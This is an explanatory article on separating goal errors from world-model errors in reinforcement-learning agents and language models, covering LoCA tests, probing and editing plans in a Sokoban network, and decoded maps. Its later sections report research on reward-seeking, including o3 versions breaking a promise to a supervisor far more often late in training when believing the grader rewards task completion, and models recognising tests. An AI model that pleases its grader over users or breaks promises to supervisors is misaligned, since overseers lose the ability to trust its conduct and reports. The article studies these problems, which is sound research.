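A goal can become mixed into a world model when the model predicts where the agent will be several steps after an action, because the answer depends on what the agent does in between. In the grid, a model of this kind predicts after the first phase that most actions lead towards T1, which is true only because the agent has been going there. The five-step model had a regret of about 34,800, compared with 1,700 for a one-step model using the same limited planning. Its predictions held the agent back even though the reward had changed and the environment's dynamics had not.

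*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test and applied it to PlaNet and to DreamerV2, which trains a policy inside a learned world model. The task was to move the tip of a two-part arm to one of two targets, using camera images. Neither method adapted properly in the second phase.

These agents do have a labelled reward model, so the researchers could plot the reward it predicted at each position. When the agent kept all its old recordings, the model still overestimated the reward at T1. When they cleared the recordings at the start of the phase, the model learned the new reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the space became completely wrong because the network had forgotten what it no longer saw. In both versions, the learned goal was wrong. The plots show only rewards, so the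 predicted dynamics may have deteriorated too.

Without such maps, a failed LoCA test doesn't show which part is faulty. Wan and colleagues list four causes of failure: updating values only for the current state, predictions that depend on an old policy, interference from old recordings, and forgetting. They overcame all four with a simpler method that uses linear functions instead of neural networks, but a neural version still failed. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding old recordings locally instead of keeping or clearing them all.

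Both LoCA studies changed only the reward, so they tested devaluation but not the causal link. A matching experiment would keep the rewards the same and change where one passage leads. An agent with successor features would be a useful comparison because it adapts easily to new rewards, but its stored features would still describe the old passages. LoCA also measures how an agent learns, so it can't be used to diagnose a network whose weights no longer change.

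### Reading and editing a learned plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target square, and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play it without a world model. The network repeats its internal computation several times before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it performs better with extra time to compute, which suggests planning but could have other causes.

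In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself by training *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would next push a box off it, and in which direction. These probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board.

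Together, the predictions for all the squares form routes from boxes to targets. The routes tend to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes change when the first route turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

The researchers then edited the agent's plans in specially built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers, with the rates for random patterns of similar size in brackets.

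| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Box's route | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is strong evidence that the network uses the decoded plan. The random patterns are an important baseline, because disturbing the first two layers with them produced the "planned" box route in almost a third of cases.

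The edits didn't change the agent's goal, since it still put every box on a target. But they didn't separate its plan from its prediction. "A box will leave this square to the right" is a prediction about the board that comes true because the agent intends to push the box that way. To edit only the world model, a researcher would have to make the network represent, for example, a wall where there is none.

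Editing only the agent's goal is hard. Making the network represent a target on a different square would lead the agent to push boxes there, but this would change its belief about where the target is, and it would still be trying to put boxes on targets. A goal edit would change what the agent does with targets it represents correctly, such as making it keep boxes off them.

A successful edit also doesn't explain why an agent fails when no one intervenes. To explain that, a researcher has to take a level the agent fails, correct one represented item and check whether the agent then succeeds. Bush and colleagues ran a version of this test, steering the agent towards the solution in levels it can't normally solve, and report that the plans influenced its behaviour as expected. If the agent solves a level after a researcher corrects its plan, it was still pursuing the intended goal there, but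 the faulty plan could have come from poor search or a wrong prediction.

### Wrong moves on a decoded map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to telling belief errors from goal errors. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. They then used a probe to reconstruct a map from the model's internal activity, and checked whether each wrong move would have been right on that map. If the goal is on the right but the reconstructed map puts it on the left, a step to the left looks like the result of a false belief.

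On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate, ranging from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on the grids. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures is explained by inaccurate internal maps rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That share is a rough estimate. The decoded map is only about 70% accurate, and some of its errors come from the probe rather than the model. The model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which shouldn't happen if the decoded map were exactly what the model acts on. Finally, any wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, since there are only four moves and sometimes two are equally good.

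The researchers also tried to change the map by copying in activity from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they edited all the layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. A probe can therefore find information in a place where changing it doesn't affect the model's choices.

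Some mistakes are hard to classify even with a full view of the task. In a separate test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The model may have treated keys as worth having, which would be a goal error, or wrongly expected to need one, which would be a world-model error. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from games to associate keys with progress, but that association could cause either error.

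Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* that language models mostly store relationships as links between pairs of items and combine the links when needed. By altering a small set of internal values, they implanted "false memories" that changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, which is close to editing only a world model. Bush and colleagues edited a plan in a different kind of network. Neither study edited a goal, and none of this work edits a goal, a plan and a prediction separately in the same network.

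### Setting a language model's beliefs to reveal its goal

If researchers can't read an agent's beliefs reliably, they may be able to choose them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this to find out whether language models try to please the *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers during training. A model that serves its users and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two as follows:

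1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. Train a copy of the model on them.
2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compare how often each copy uses each style.

If a copy's style follows the grader's supposed preference in both versions, the model is favouring the grader. The documents describe only what the grader and the users prefer, so they give the model no example of AI behaviour to imitate.

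The researchers first changed only one preference at a time, but they couldn't tell from the results whom a model was serving. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Changing one belief had changed another, so the model appeared to have a different goal. The researchers therefore stated two opposing preferences, which prevents a model from inferring one from the other.

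To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think their training had not fully overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader.

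They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. The clearest result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

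| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents gave the leadership the opposite preference. The late version kept the promise 91% of the time under one belief, so misunderstanding the task can't explain why it broke the promise so often under the other. The researchers measure such gaps in log-odds, which don't level off near 0% and 100%. The gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

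The design depends on the model holding the new beliefs. A model that ignored the documents would show no gap and look as if it didn't care about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to use what they had learned on more complex tasks, even when they could recall it in answer to a direct question. They also checked whether the trend arose because later versions were better at absorbing documents, and found that this didn't adequately explain it. The extra training might have changed more than the intended beliefs, and they didn't compare the models broadly before and after. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

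It would be much easier to state the preferences in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a model might treat an odd claim as false, or recognise a test and do what the tester appears to want. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) raises a related problem for experiments borrowed from psychology. A language model, unlike a rat, has been trained on descriptions of how people respond in such experiments, so it may reproduce the expected response by continuing a familiar kind of text. If a language model switched levers after being told that coins are now worthless, that would therefore be weak evidence about its goal. It would be better to let the model learn about the change through the results of its own actions.

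Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, who also used artificial documents to give a model beliefs, in this case about what reward models prefer, and found that it behaved accordingly. They also cite a finding from Anthropic that suppressing an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The suppression might have weakened a wish to satisfy the grader or a belief that a grader was present, and either would lower the reward.

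### Whether there is a goal to find

Some of these agents may have no distinct goal. The CoinRun agent's two networks favoured different places, and a heavily trained rat presses a lever for food it doesn't want. Van Seijen and colleagues note that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour, and that artificial agents needn't fit neuroscientists' two categories, habitual and model-based. If an agent has neither a separate goal nor a separate world model, it is a mistake to ask which of them is wrong.

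The devaluation test can detect the simplest case. If an agent's choice stays the same however the values of the outcomes change, and also when the action no longer causes the outcome, there is little reason to attribute the choice to a goal. If the choice changes as a particular combination of goal and beliefs predicts, that combination is a useful description even if no part of the network corresponds to the goal or the beliefs.

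Some evidence suggests that language models' stated preferences have this structure. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two final outcomes. For example, one starting situation might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20%. If a model values the good outcome at 1 and the bad one at 0, it should value the starting situations at 0.7 and 0.2. The outcome values and the probabilities determine what the starting values should be, so a model's answers can fail to fit. The researchers found a closer fit in more capable models. However, these are stated preferences about described situations, and a model might not act on them.

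An agent may also have different goals in different settings, which is more troublesome. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, because a model may reason about graders when writing code and about the user when chatting. A test on coding tasks then gives a result that holds for coding but may be wrong for conversations. An engineer would have to repeat the test in each setting that matters and, if the measured goal changed between settings, train the agent across all of them. Langosco and colleagues broadened training in this way by placing coins at random, which worked even though nobody had established whether the original agent wanted to reach the end of the level or expected to find the coin there.
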